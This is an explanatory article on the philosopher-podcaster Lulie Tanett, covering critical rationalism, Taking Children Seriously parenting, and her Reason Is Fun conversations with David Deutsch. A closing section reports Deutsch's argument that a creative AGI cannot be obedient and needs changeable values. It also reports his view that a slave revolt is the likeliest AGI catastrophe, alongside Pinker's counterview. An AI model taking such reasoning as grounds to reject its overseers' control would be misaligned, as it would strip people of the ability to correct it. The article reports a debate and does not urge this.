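# Lulie Tanett: her critical rationalism, her work with David Deutsch and her public views

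## Who is Lulie Tanett, and how did she come to critical rationalism?

Lulie Tanett is a writer and podcast host from Oxford, England. She works on critical rationalism, the philosopher Karl Popper's (1902–1994) view that knowledge grows by guessing and criticising, and that nothing justifies a theory or makes it probable. Popper developed this view mainly for science, and Tanett applies it to education, motivation, emotion and why people get stuck. She posts on X as @reasonisfun, and in 2023 and 2024 she released seven podcast episodes with the physicist David Deutsch under the title *Reason Is Fun*. The title refers to her thesis that what is rational and what is fun are the same.

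Tanett grew up around critical rationalist ideas rather than converting to them later. According to the undated biography that she and Deutsch provide for listeners of *Reason Is Fun*, she grew up in Oxford, was educated at home, and was raised under Taking Children Seriously (TCS), a philosophy of parenting and education. TCS draws on Popper's theory of knowledge and holds that children are full people whom nobody should coerce. By contrast, Sarah Fitz-Claridge, the English writer who launched TCS, had never heard of Popper until she met Deutsch as an adult.

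The biography establishes what kind of upbringing Tanett had, but not what she read or when, including how much Popper she encountered as a child. Parents can bring up a child this way without having heard of Popper, and Fitz-Claridge has met many who do. Tanett still chose to make critical rationalism her subject as an adult.

### Guessing and criticising

Suppose someone's reading lamp goes out. They start with a guess, not by collecting observations of lamps, and the guess is that the bulb has blown. They put in a new bulb and the lamp stays dark, which counts against that guess. They then guess that the fuse has blown, and when they replace it, the light comes on. On Popper's account, the fuse theory has only survived a test that could have refuted it. It has not been proved, because the old fuse may have been fine and a loose wire may have shifted while they fiddled with the plug.

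Popper denied that the test made the fuse theory more likely, though most people would say it did. Anything offered in support of a theory needs support itself, and past successes support a prediction only if one already assumes that the future will resemble the past. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, the philosopher David Miller (2007) calls the belief that rationality needs justification a simple and ancient mistake. He thinks nobody can answer the question of what our theories rest on, so he would ask instead how to expose their faults, which people can do.

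There are two well-known difficulties. The first is that a failed test does not show which assumption was wrong. The replacement bulb, for example, might also have been a dud. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and Tanett discussed it, among other topics, on the podcast *Do Explain*, as its host Christofer Lövgren notes in *Why Fun Matters and Suffering Is Always Bad*. Popperians usually answer that "the new bulb is a dud" is another guess, which can also be tested.

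The other difficulty is practical. If surviving a test doesn't make a theory more probable, it is unclear why anyone should rely on that theory tomorrow rather than on an untested rival. Popperians answer that one can prefer the theory that has best stood up to criticism without calling it probable. Their critics think this preference tacitly relies on the assumption Popperians reject, that the future will resemble the past. Philosophers still disagree about this.

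### David Deutsch

Deutsch is the main link between Popper's philosophy of science and Tanett's upbringing. He is a physicist at Oxford University and a pioneer of quantum computing. He also works on constructor theory, an attempt to state the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. His two books for general readers, *The Fabric of Reality* and *The Beginning of Infinity*, apply Popper's view of knowledge well beyond science. On his interview show Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen described Deutsch as a "maximum philosopher of freedom", a description that fits TCS at least as well as it fits the physics.

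The clearest account of what Deutsch added to Popper is Fitz-Claridge's *What is the relationship between Karl Popper's epistemology, and his own ideas* (2022). Popper described how people discover things that nobody knew before. Deutsch claims that a child learning something everybody else already knows has to go through the same process, because a mind cannot tell what is new to the world from what is new only to itself. He also extends the account to knowledge that people hold unconsciously or cannot put into words.

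### The case against coercing children

The slogan of Taking Children Seriously, the movement's website, is that children are people, "not pets, prisoners or property". In a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Fitz-Claridge (2021) compared the present view of children with old views of women. She expects that people will one day find the supposed differences between adults and children either unreal or no excuse for not taking children seriously.

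The Taking Children Seriously movement defines coercion broadly, as making someone act against their own wishes. Its contributors include rewards for good behaviour, praise meant to steer a child, compulsory chores and the "natural consequences" that parents arrange to teach a lesson. One contributor also gives a definition that doesn't require a second person. Under it, someone is coerced if they have two incompatible wants and act on one while the other is still active, as when a dieter eats the salad but still wants the crisps. This second definition matters a good deal for Tanett's later work on motivation.

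The Popperian argument starts from Popper's rejection of what he called the bucket theory of the mind, the idea that knowledge pours in from outside through the senses or from a teacher. People interpret everything they see and hear through theories they already hold, so a pupil can only guess at what the teacher means and then look for faults in the guess. A parent who simply imposes a rule therefore cannot put an understanding of it into the child's mind. The child is left with a constraint whose reasons she does not grasp, which she cannot adapt to a new situation or improve, and which conflicts with her other ideas. Because parents also make mistakes, enforcement protects their errors along with their good advice.

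The argument has a gap. If nobody can put ideas directly into someone else's mind, then a coercive parent can't either, and a child forced into a coat will go on making her own guesses about coats, weather and parents. Coercion can do the damage TCS writers describe only if it interferes with her guessing and criticising, by making it frightening or pointless to question the rule. That is plausible, but it is a psychological claim that does not follow from Popper's theory of knowledge.

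None of the academic Popperians whom Fitz-Claridge sought out in the early years accepted Deutsch's point about learning what others already know, and they opposed letting children run their own lives as firmly as anyone else did. Popper's own views support TCS only in part. He dreamed of a school where no pupil would have to listen to unwanted answers to questions nobody had asked, but in a 1993 interview he warned that television was leading society away from civilisation and called for restrictions on it. Fitz-Claridge acknowledges all this. She also warns against treating TCS as a deduction from Popper, which in her experience makes it "hyperrational" and loveless. Her own objection to coercion came first, and it was moral. She believes children have as much right to control their lives as adults do.

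In everyday use, the theory is gentler than it might sound. In *My child refuses to wear a coat in the cold* (2024), Fitz-Claridge answers a parent whose two-year-old has meltdowns when offered a coat. She first asks the parent to imagine a husband writing the same letter about his wife. Then she considers why the child refuses. The child may not be cold, a seam or label may scratch, or she may hate this coat but love another. Several loose layers might work instead, or soft wool worn inside out, or hand warmers. If the child still wants to go out without a coat, the parent should bring it along in case she wants it later, because leaving it at home to teach her a lesson would be coercion.

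Frostbite is the obvious worry. Fitz-Claridge argues that a child whose parents do not habitually thwart her has reason to listen when they warn her of a real danger, while a child who obeys only under supervision has no protection once the parent is out of sight. She tells of setting out for a playground with her young daughter in the worst cold she had ever felt. At the bottom of the short driveway, the girl said it was too cold and they should go back in. The story is appealing, but it is a single example. It also shows that the method relies on the child feeling discomfort before the harm is done, which happens with cold air but not with tooth decay.

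### Who started it

Accounts conflict on how the movement began. Deutsch and Tanett say Deutsch "co-founded" TCS. According to iiab.live's *Taking Children Seriously*, a May 2023 copy of the Wikipedia article, the movement began in 1994 as a mailing list that Fitz-Claridge and Deutsch created together. Fitz-Claridge wrote *How did Taking Children Seriously start?* (2022) to correct accounts like that one.

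By her account, she was looking for like-minded parents in London in 1988, while pregnant with her first child, and found none. An acquaintance in America put her in touch with Deutsch because he shared her educational philosophy. She already had the conviction and some of the arguments, but Deutsch had the theory that connected them, and he told her to read Popper's *Objective Knowledge*. In 1992 she started a paper journal for home educators in London. Some subscribers grew angry when she would not print their articles in favour of coercion, and a friend, Kolya Wolf, suggested that she rename it *Taking Children Seriously*. Neither she nor Deutsch liked the name, but they could not think of a better one before the next issue was due. Deutsch and Wolf then began writing for it.

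The mailing list started in November 1994, and Deutsch had no part in creating it. He thought parents would not be interested, and he didn't join until 1996. A website followed in October 1997, with his help.

This account is one person's memory of events about thirty years ago, given in a dispute about credit. But it is detailed, and generous to Deutsch on everything except the list, which makes it easier to believe. "Co-founder" is fair if it means that he supplied the philosophical theory and wrote for the journal early on. The claim that the two of them launched the movement together as a mailing list is inconsistent with her account. Either way, when Tanett interviewed Deutsch on the podcast in 2023, she was questioning someone who had helped create the philosophy she grew up in. She presses him about anger and about whether thinking needs a body, but they already shared most of their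 premises.

### The toddler and the medicine

The most awkward case for TCS came up on an email list for parents in about 1999. A mother wrote that her toddler refused a daily medicine he needed to stay alive, that she and his father had been holding him down to make him swallow it, and that she wanted a less traumatic way. Other parents suggested hiding it in food or bribing him with candy. Fitz-Claridge, then known as Sarah Lawrence, accused the mother of abuse and said that in the boy's place she would kick the mother with a hobnailed boot.

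Dawn Friedman (2003), who tells the story in *Taking Children Seriously*, was on the list herself when she had a new baby, and later looked into the movement with some sympathy. She concluded that less coercion is better but that none at all is too much to ask. TCS parents compared her making her son go to bed to rape or beating, which she found far-fetched. She would buy a child a fancier toothbrush but still insist on brushing, because she would have to pay the dental bills.

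The movement's answer to cases like these is the "common preference", a solution that everyone involved likes better than what they first wanted. It differs from a compromise, in which each side gives something up. For a child who finds brushing painful, it might be a softer brush, mouthwash or special gum. Contributors to the TCS site have since argued that a child's terror of medicine comes mostly from the fear of force and the loss of control over his own body, and that he might put up with the nasty taste if the choice were really his. In an emergency, when there is no time to ask, they would save the child's life first.

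The point about control is a good one, and parents can use it whatever they think of the rest. But neither answer covers the toddler on the email list. His next dose isn't an emergency that leaves no time to talk, but it can't wait until somebody thinks of a solution, and TCS writers concede that solutions are sometimes hard to find. If the dose is due before anyone finds one, either TCS stretches the emergency exception to cover it and so allows what Fitz-Claridge called abuse, or the boy goes without it.

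One line on the site suggests a solution. According to it, a police force should have an ethos of respecting human rights and expect some failures, rather than write exceptions into the ethos. Applied to the medicine, that would mean holding the boy down tonight, counting it as a failure and looking harder for an alternative tomorrow. This position seems defensible, and it is very different from the hobnailed boot.

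Friedman's article drew more letters than any other the magazine *Brain, Child* had published. One reader, Lisa Rubenstein, asked who is taking the other nineteen children seriously if one in a group of twenty does not want to sit down for the story. TCS writers largely accept this difficulty when it comes to schools. It is just about possible for a family of five to find something they all want, but not for hundreds of pupils. So these writers regard even famously free schools, such as Summerhill in England, as coercive, and suggest that the nearest thing to a non-coercive school is a whole town without its schools.

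Friedman's last objection was that nobody could show that TCS works. In 2003 the first children raised under it from infancy were only reaching their teens, and she looked forward to hearing from them.

### What Tanett has done in public

Friedman was waiting for adults who had grown up under TCS to talk about it, and Tanett is one who does. On 12 April 2023 the podcaster Arjun Khemani interviewed her about her childhood, non-coercive schools and other topics.

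Her example is useful but weak evidence, because she is a single case and a person who makes the philosophy her life's work is not a typical product of it. TCS writers would not want to use her as proof anyway. They hold that no study of upbringing can control for the ideas in people's heads, and that coercing a child would be wrong even if it did no lasting harm. That position is consistent as long as they give good outcomes as little weight as bad ones. One contributor is less consistent. This writer reports that people often say their parents took them seriously and that they wish they had had a conventional childhood, but that on closer inspection their idea of TCS always turns out to be mistaken. Popper spent much of his career warning against explaining away counterexamples in this way.

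The rest of her public work is mostly conversation. When she first appeared on *Do Explain*, in episode 7, Lövgren introduced her as a writer specialising in "applied critical rationalism", with interests including education, memetics (the study of how ideas spread) and productivity. Her website at the time was reasonisfun.com. By episode 52 she had a second account, @metaLulie, and a second site, lulie.co.uk, and was training to teach the Alexander Technique, a practice of noticing and releasing habitual tension. Lövgren's notes are undated, so this order relies on the episode numbers. An explainer by Lulie, *Introduction to Alexander Technique*, is almost certainly hers.

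That later appearance, *POPPER WHY HAVE YOU FORSAKEN ME*, challenged her own philosophy to some extent. Lövgren had her compare critical rationalism with the "meta-rationality" of the writer David Chapman, who is interested in how people judge when a system of reasoning fits their situation. They discussed, among other things, whether the idea of a universal theory of knowledge is coherent. This matters for someone with her background because, if there is no single account of how knowledge grows, Deutsch's inference from scientists to toddlers fails, and TCS has to rest on its moral argument alone.

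*Reason Is Fun* is her largest body of work, about eight hours of audio in all.

| Date | Episode | Main subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2023 | −1 | Artificial general intelligence, and how it differs from present AI | 1 hr 1 min |
| 22 April 2023 | 0 | Effective altruism (a movement to do the most good by evidence and reasoning), existential risk, and a rival movement for faster technological progress | 1 hr 40 min |
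| 6 May 2023 | 1 | Fun, anger and suffering | 1 hr 12 min |
| 23 May 2023 | 2 | Knowledge that is not in words, and quantum physics | 1 hr 11 min |
| 3 June 2023 | 3 | Knowledge that is not in words, and whether thinking needs a body | 1 hr 16 min |
| 3 January 2024 | 4 | How people make decisions | 54 min |
| 4 January 2024 | 5 | Decisions again, with a guest, Mark Alexander | 49 min |

She planned to release an episode every second Saturday, and roughly did so until June 2023. After a seven-month gap, she released two episodes in January 2024 to accompany a course on decision-making from a company called Art of Accomplishment. Alexander produced the course, and Tanett offered listeners a discount code and told them she would be taking it herself.

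In August 2026 the podcast's page still showed nothing newer than 4 January 2024. According to the biography there, she is "currently" in teacher training for the Alexander Technique, but the biography is undated, so this could mean any time since the podcast began. Neither that page nor Lövgren's notes show whether she qualified, or what she was working on in 2025 and 2026.

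## What does she mean by "reason is fun"?

Besides equating what is rational with what is fun, Deutsch and Tanett hold that epistemology (the theory of knowledge), morality and enjoyment are "all deeply interconnected and compatible". This is a much stronger claim than that people learn better when they enjoy themselves. If the rational and the fun are the same, then everything rational must be fun and vice versa. Both implications look false, since few people enjoy filling in a tax return, which is rational, and plenty of people have had fun driving too fast, which isn't.

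The thesis depends on what "fun" means. Tanett draws on Deutsch for this and questions him about it throughout the series. Her arguments are mostly in the audio, and the published notes list her topics and some of her claims but seldom her reasons. Deutsch explained his reasoning more fully to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*.

### Deutsch's fun criterion

Deutsch starts from the different kinds of knowledge in a mind. Some of it is explicit, meaning that a person can put it into words, such as an exercise book's instruction to do a set number of repetitions and power through. Some is inexplicit, and his favourite example is grammar, because people know that a sentence is wrong but often can't say why. People also hold ideas unconsciously, and he counts what is in their genes as knowledge too, since he defines knowledge as information with causal power.

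All of this knowledge contains some truth and some error. When two pieces of it conflict, nobody can know beforehand which one is mistaken. If a woman follows the exercise book and dismisses her reluctance as weakness, she protects the book from her only criticism of it, and the book may be wrong about her knee. If she gives in to the reluctance without thinking, she protects the reluctance from criticism, and she may just be tired. Deutsch thinks shielding one idea in this way is always a mistake, and "not doing that is what I call the fun criterion". He uses "fun" to mean creating knowledge while the different kinds of knowledge are in harmony, and he doesn't think it is an emotion.

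Reading this as "do whatever you feel like" would give feelings the same immunity that the exercise book had. Intellectual people probably make the opposite mistake more often. A contributor to Taking Children Seriously's *Think flow* calls it "the rationalist mistake of fetishising the explicit", here the assumption that families solve their problems only through explicit discussion.

Fun in this sense is also compatible with pain. When Patel brought up exercise, which hurts at first but which people come to enjoy, Deutsch agreed that physical pain can come with joy. When it doesn't, a person can ask whether the activity could become fun, and if she can't make it fun, that is a reason to stop. He objects to "no pain, no gain" because someone can follow it mechanically, checking only that the pain is there, and so rule out asking whether the activity could be fun. She then suffers and gets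 stuck, because she has no way to reach a better theory of exercise.

Deutsch admits all this is rough. He can't define fun precisely, and he thinks nobody could without a much better theory of creativity and conscious experience.

In episode 1, he and Tanett discussed how this differs from mindless fun. Someone scrolling through a phone at one in the morning may be enjoying it, but it isn't fun by Deutsch's definition, because he is learning little and part of him wants to be asleep. A video game may well be fun in Deutsch's sense, since TCS writers think players pick up inexplicit knowledge that they can use in any creative work. Deutsch made the difference clearer when Patel asked whether he would enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a simulated life that is better than the real one in every way and whose occupant forgets that it is simulated. Deutsch said he would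 not, for reasons unrelated to how pleasant it would be. He would be trying to discover laws of physics that somebody had made up to manipulate him, while things went wrong in the world outside.

The thesis is most convincing in a more everyday example from the rationality forum LessWrong. A commenter there called Lulie, a self-described critical rationalist who is very probably Tanett, separates two reactions to somebody being wrong on the internet. One is "This can't stand", which is uncomfortable, as if the other person had breached tribal honour. The other is closer to surprised curiosity about how anyone came to think so differently. Both might lead to a reply, but the curious person can bear to find out that she was the one who was wrong.

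### The woman and the needle

In episode 5, Deutsch and Tanett used needle phobia as an example of conflicting wants. Suppose a woman wants a vaccination before a trip but dreads the injection. She could use willpower to get vaccinated. In TCS terms, though, she would be coercing herself, because she would still dread the injection. She would probably have the same struggle next time, and she would have learned nothing about what frightens her.

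She could also try decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. She would give each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be for her. Suppose the dread has a utility of −10 and the illness has a utility of −1,000, and the vaccine would fully protect her against the illness, which she otherwise has a 2 per cent chance of catching. Having the injection has an expected utility of −10. Skipping it has an expected utility of 0.02 × −1,000, or −20, so she should have it. But she already wanted to have it. The dread is a fixed number in this calculation, and nothing in the method prompts her to ask what it is about.

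In the notes to episode 5, Deutsch and Tanett put a pile-of-poo emoji next to decision theory. Deutsch argued in the previous episode that people don't generally choose this way, and that decisions rest on creative thinking rather than on analysing data. On his view, the woman would do better to treat her dread as an idea that may be partly right. Perhaps she once fainted while sitting up, or a nurse held her down when she was six. She could lie down, look away, use a numbing cream or ask whether the vaccine comes as a nasal spray. She might end up wanting the injection without reservation. Taking Children Seriously describes learning as changing preferences, whereas the calculation took hers as given.

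A decision theorist would reply that the nasal spray is just one more option, with its own number. This seems right. Decision theory can usefully check whether someone's choices are consistent without explaining where the options come from, and it can help them work out how much trouble a better option is worth. Deutsch's criticism works against people who think the calculation is all there is to thinking.

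The creative approach treats a conflict within one person the way TCS treats a conflict between people, by looking for a solution that every side likes. Lulie draws this parallel on LessWrong, where she suggests that different parts of a person may work much as different people do. She argues that dealing with the world and dealing with oneself are both hard, so people with a method for one have an incentive to reuse it for the other. The analogy has limits, because a child can say that the label on her coat scratches, but the woman can only guess at the reasons for her dread. She may settle too quickly on a guess that flatters her.

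Deutsch and Tanett contrast "shoulds" with a version of morality that is non-coercive and fun. They ask why anyone would need the word "should", and they hold that wants rest on morality. One way to read this is that a man who wants to visit a friend in hospital already wants to go partly because he thinks friends matter, so telling himself that he should go adds pressure but no new reason.

### Suffering, emotion and hangups

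Tanett's most distinctive claims are about feelings. One of them, that suffering is always bad, is in the title of Lövgren's first episode with her. Given Deutsch's point about exercise, this need not mean that running marathons is bad, because pain and suffering are different things. The claim is also compatible with accepting suffering for the sake of something else, as people do when they grieve for a loved one but would not give up the love to escape the grief. In episode 5, she, Deutsch and their guest Mark Alexander discussed the bolder question of whether anyone ever has to suffer. If every case of suffering comes from a problem that somebody could solve, then nobody has to, at least in principle, though this is little help to someone who is grieving now.

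She and Deutsch also debated whether anger is an appropriate response to suffering elsewhere in the world. The thesis that reason is fun makes this question difficult. Anger at cruelty seems decent and gets people to act, but angry people are often slow to notice faults in their own views.

In episode 4, she proposed that people need emotions to act, which she called her "hot take". She called a further idea, about method acting, her "crackpot take". Deutsch thinks the main ingredient of a decision is creativity, and that even fun is not an emotion. They also compared two ways of settling decisions, the version of principles used by the company Art of Accomplishment and Deutsch's institutions. He usually uses "institutions" to mean established practices that carry knowledge so that nobody has to work it out again.

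In episode 5, Alexander asked what a hangup is, and Deutsch answered by talking about mental blocks and how to get back to solving problems creatively. A person with a hangup, then, has a problem she can't currently think about well. On this view, problems themselves are pleasurable, so the misery comes from being blocked. The advice was to feel better before working on the problem, because letting oneself feel an emotion frees up creativity.

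Tanett said she struggles with this step. She wanted to know when to go into a feeling she is resisting and when to analyse the problem behind it. Deutsch interjected that everything in the mind worth calling "mind" is creative. If so, feeling and analysing may both be ways of solving the problem, but she would still have to decide which to do first. The advice to "feel better" is also hard to follow for someone whose trouble is that she can't. Her question is a better test of the theory than the needle, because she accepts the theory and has tried to live by it.

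### Whether thinking needs a body

Tanett and Deutsch debated in episode 3 whether cognition is embodied, meaning that thinking depends on having a body. They warned listeners that neither of them knew much about some of the topics. Deutsch told Patel that the brain is a computer that can run any program, given enough memory and time. In his view, if some part of the brain is needed for love, an artificial device that sent the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would do just as well. A body may supply a mind with information and problems, but the mind doesn't need any particular kind of flesh.

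The body matters more to Tanett, who is training to teach the Alexander Technique. Even so, when she asked on LessWrong why people need to meet in person to build trust, she guessed that the reason was "information bandwidth". Watching someone move about a room provides a lot of information that a screen doesn't, at least until virtual reality improves. Deutsch could accept that, since human thinking may rely heavily on the body in practice even if a mind could in principle do without one.

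The technique originated with F. M. Alexander (1869–1955), an Australian actor. According to the notes in *Alexander Technique*, he developed laryngitis whenever he performed Shakespeare. He watched himself in mirrors and saw that he was tensing his neck and body, but the wrong way of standing and speaking felt right to him, and he couldn't stop just by trying to. *An Education For Life* (Woods, Glover and Woodman, 2020) describes the technique as a way of learning about the self as a unity of mind and body. A certified teacher guides pupils by hand and voice, often through everyday movements such as walking and standing.

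The explainer that is almost certainly Tanett's describes it as a way of approaching any action, with posture as a by-product. To pick up a ball, a pupil first intends to have it in her hand and widens her awareness to include the room, the route and her own body. If she notices an impulse to march over and grab the ball, she waits instead of acting on it, but without holding herself back. If she still wants the ball, she may find herself moving towards it with no sense of effort.

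The pause is the link to free thought, because it lets someone accept or decline a first reaction that may not represent everything she thinks and wants. This is close to the fun criterion, since she has time to notice whether her other ideas conflict with the reaction before she acts. The explainer also contains something like an answer to Tanett's question in episode 5. By widening her awareness, a person can experience an overwhelming emotion as one thing among many, so that she can think about it while still feeling it. *Alexander Technique* quotes someone named Lulie, who finds it strange that people furrow their brows to think, because it "reads as pain", as if concentrating weren't nice.

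Woods and colleagues credit the technique with therapeutic benefits. But evidence that it improves movement would not show that people who learn it reason better. Tanett supports the claim that it improves reasoning mainly with her own experience. Lövgren raised his criticisms of the technique with her in episode 50 of Do Explain.

### Can fun mislead?

A serious objection to the thesis is that a person's ideas might be in perfect harmony and all be wrong. Alexander's bad habit felt right to him, and he discovered the fault only by watching himself in mirrors. Conspiracy theories are fun, and believers often describe the pleasure of everything fitting together.

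Deutsch partly answers this by describing the fun criterion as a mode of criticism. A lack of fun suggests that something is wrong, but having fun proves nothing, just as passing a test doesn't prove a theory. A happy but mistaken conspiracy theorist therefore doesn't refute Deutsch, but this makes fun a much weaker guide than the slogan suggests. In *Playfulness Versus Epistemic Traps*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2022) defends a more modest relation between reason and fun. He recommends trying out other belief systems for pleasure, which can get people out of a closed way of thinking whether or not the pleasure is a guide to truth.

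Cruelty is a harder case for the thesis than error. If a bully enjoys himself wholeheartedly, the thesis seems to imply that his bullying is rational. TCS writers would say that his preferences can change as he learns, which is true, but he has to want to learn. Deutsch could also invoke anti-rational memes, his term for ideas that spread by disabling people's ability to criticise them, and say that the bully's mind only seems to be in harmony. That may be true of many bullies, but if it has to be true of all of them, no bully could count as evidence against the thesis.

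A father who gets up at three in the morning to feed a baby may want the baby fed and still hate being awake. He can look for improvements, such as sharing the nights with someone, and he may come to resent it less. But if a dog that may have rabies bites the woman with the needle phobia, she needs injections promptly, even if she still dreads them. If she thinks they can wait, overriding her own judgment and following a doctor's could save her life. This contradicts the claim, published by Taking Children Seriously, that "no good can come" of overriding one's own wisdom to do what someone else thinks best.

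The advice works better where a mistake does less harm. *On Trusting Your Sense of Fun* (2013), a philosophy blog post, recommends following one's sense of fun over a vague sense of duty. One reader agreed entirely but complained that academia was going the other way, with narrow conferences and dull themed issues of journals. Deutsch made a related argument to Patel about careers. Someone who subordinates everything to a fifty-year goal may find out too late that it was the wrong one, while a mistake about the next six months is easy to correct. This is a good reason to take boredom seriously when choosing what to work on, but not to skip obligations such as filing a tax return.

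### One theory for everything

David Chapman's ideas raise a different difficulty, which Tanett discussed with Lövgren and Jake Orthwein, a writer and filmmaker, in episode 52 of *Do Explain*. They considered whether a universal theory of knowledge is coherent, and whether a mind represents the world by mirroring it or by picking out what it can do there, as when someone sees a chair as something to sit on. They also discussed how genes are not theories.

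That last point matters for the fun criterion. Deutsch lists genes, habits, feelings and written rules together as ideas that can conflict and be mistaken. If an inborn fear of heights makes no claim about the world, it can't contradict a safety manual. It can only push a person away from the edge, while the manual makes her more willing to go forward. Then the two could "criticize" each other only metaphorically, and she would need another way to decide between them.

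Deutsch's definition of knowledge as information with causal power gives him an answer, because it doesn't require knowledge to be a statement. An inborn fear can be mistaken in the sense that it suits the situation badly, as on a glass floor that will easily hold her weight. In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), an interview, he also defends the breadth of Popper's philosophy in general terms, saying that it is broad because it is deep and that its one idea is to begin with problems. Chapman's readers could agree to begin there and still ask how people judge which way of reasoning suits a given problem.

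Tanett appears only loosely committed to her side of this argument. Lövgren describes critical rationalism as Tanett's "current" position. On LessWrong, Tanett says she is interested in how it and Bayesian rationality, which treats beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in, could improve each other.

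## What has she said about AGI and existential risk?

Tanett has mainly discussed artificial intelligence in public by asking Deutsch about it. She began the podcast *Reason Is Fun* with two episodes on the subject in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The podcast's published notes don't include her own opinion on whether AI is dangerous or whether a program could be a person.

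In *AGI (with David Deutsch)* (2023), released on 8 April, Tanett asked Deutsch about his disagreements with "the prevailing view" of AGI and modern AI. Part of the disagreement is about what AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means. Most people use the term for an AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. Deutsch means a program that can create new explanations, which in his view would make it a person, and he regards that as a wholly different type of technology from ChatGPT. He doesn't doubt that someone will build one. Two weeks before Tanett's episode, Ferriss's *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant* (2023) listed "The Inevitability of Artificial General Intelligence" among its topics.

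Tanett and Deutsch also discussed the limits of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They talked too about why the Turing test "is not a test". In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. When Patel asked Deutsch about a program that makes a trillion dollars on the stock market, Deutsch credited the money to whoever thought of how to search for the trades. His answer suggests that he objects to the Turing test because a judge who sees only a conversation can't tell whether the program or its programmers did the thinking.

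The call cut out before they had finished. A listener later asked Tanett whether she had ever got back to Deutsch's opinion on why ChatGPT could not do the "hackwork" that makes up 90 per cent of a programmer's job. If the listener describes his opinion correctly, it has aged badly, because AI now does much of that work.

Khemani and Tanett start discussing AGI about twenty minutes into his interview with her. That is the best place to listen for her own view, because she was answering the questions.

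### Effective altruism and effective accelerationism

In the episode of 22 April, Tanett asked Deutsch about the epistemology of effective altruism, how to make progress when nobody can predict what people will discover, and whether to worry about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). A month later she apologised for releasing an episode late, explaining that it was the weekend of Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. She seems to have had more than a passing interest in the movement, but this doesn't show that she agreed with effective altruists about AI.

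Many people who worry about AI ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, from December 2023, Deutsch told the psychologist Steven Pinker why he objects to the question. Someone who answers "zero" is saying that no evidence could change their mind. Someone who answers "one in a million" will hear that this is still far too high, because the loss would be infinite and so any sacrifice to avoid it is justified. Yet the number described only that person's state of mind. Deutsch would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular machine.

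Pinker defended assigning probabilities to predictions as a discipline. He said forecasters who do this and revise their estimates as news comes in regularly beat newspaper pundits. Deutsch is right about the trap, but it depends on treating the loss as infinite. Leaving future generations aside, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people works out at 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify large but not unlimited spending. Tanett may be less hostile to such calculations than Deutsch, since she has expressed interest in combining critical rationalism with Bayesian thinking, though she wasn't discussing AI at the time.

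In the second half of the episode she turned to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the rival movement for faster technological progress. The episode notes list @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, as a guest. She asked whether the movement's "thermodynamic physics" was "legit". Supporters of e/acc start from the idea that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to settle into arrangements that dissipate more of it. They see life, markets and AI as examples, and conclude that people should help the process along.

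This was a sensible question to ask a physicist, but even good physics would not establish e/acc's conclusion. A forest fire dissipates energy very well, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to spread it. Deutsch also explains progress differently. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he says that only creativity can explain how Manhattan has changed in the past thousand years, because no natural process will ever produce a skyscraper.

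Deutsch is less of an accelerationist than his optimism might suggest. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch would not stop research just because it might discover something, but he thought it could be reasonable to secure the laboratories first, and he accepted a temporary halt in principle. He called this a problem of scheduling. People who fear AGI could likewise argue that safety research should come first. Deutsch's answer, in the conversation with Pinker, was that an AGI safety researcher is like a starship safety researcher, who can't say what will be dangerous about starships because nobody knows what technology they will use.

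Deutsch's work on universality, creativity and knowledge has changed at least one effective altruist's mind about AI risk. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who had believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat.

### Why an AGI would be a person

The argument starts from the universal computer, which can run any program. Deutsch says he proved that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that a physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so there must be a program that would do what a brain does, though nobody yet knows how to write it.

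Deutsch then argues that no mind could be of a higher kind than ours. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks some ideas may be beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that a brain can already run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory. He told Naval that people are universal because they can reach any idea and criticise it. An engineer can consider making wings out of paper and reject the idea without building the plane, but evolution can't do that because every intermediate creature has to stay alive. If people can already reach any explanation, an AGI would have the same range, including the capacity to be good or evil.

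This step is weaker than the one about computers. A laptop can also run any program, but it won't discover anything if it only runs a spreadsheet. So Deutsch must also claim that the software in human minds can grasp any explanation. He argues that anyone who thinks some idea is beyond us should explain why, and says he hasn't heard a good explanation. That is a reason to keep trying to understand things, but it doesn't settle whether Rees is right.

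Pinker asked why a powerful computer should care whether it was a slave. Following the philosopher David Hume, he treats a system's goals as separate from its intelligence, so engineers might build a brilliant machine that was content to serve. Deutsch answered that a creative machine can't be obedient. He gave the example of a machine built in 1900 to work out how to generate plenty of electricity, and limited to the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant. It would never have invented nuclear power, because nobody then would have included the properties of the uranium atom. Pinker granted that the machine would need unlimited knowledge, but asked why it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch said it would need values it could change in order to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and that with fixed values it would eventually reach a dead end.

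If an AGI is a person, making it do huge computations for us is slavery. Deutsch thinks a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe. He proposes treating AGIs as open societies treat people, by relying on what Popper called traditions of criticism. These are the customs and institutions that let people challenge ideas and rulers without wrecking everything. He says creating an AGI without giving it the means to join our society would be a crime against both the AGI and humanity.

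Pinker doubted that an AGI would be someone who could be enslaved, since a machine might solve every problem we gave it and feel nothing. Deutsch replied with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. He argued that if the person's inner life faded out while the computation carried on, something other than computation must have been producing it, which he regards as dualism, the view that minds are something over and above the physical world. Pinker said the brain's material might be what matters, which isn't dualism. Pinker doesn't think anyone can settle the question, and he would build AI as tools.

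### AGIs and children

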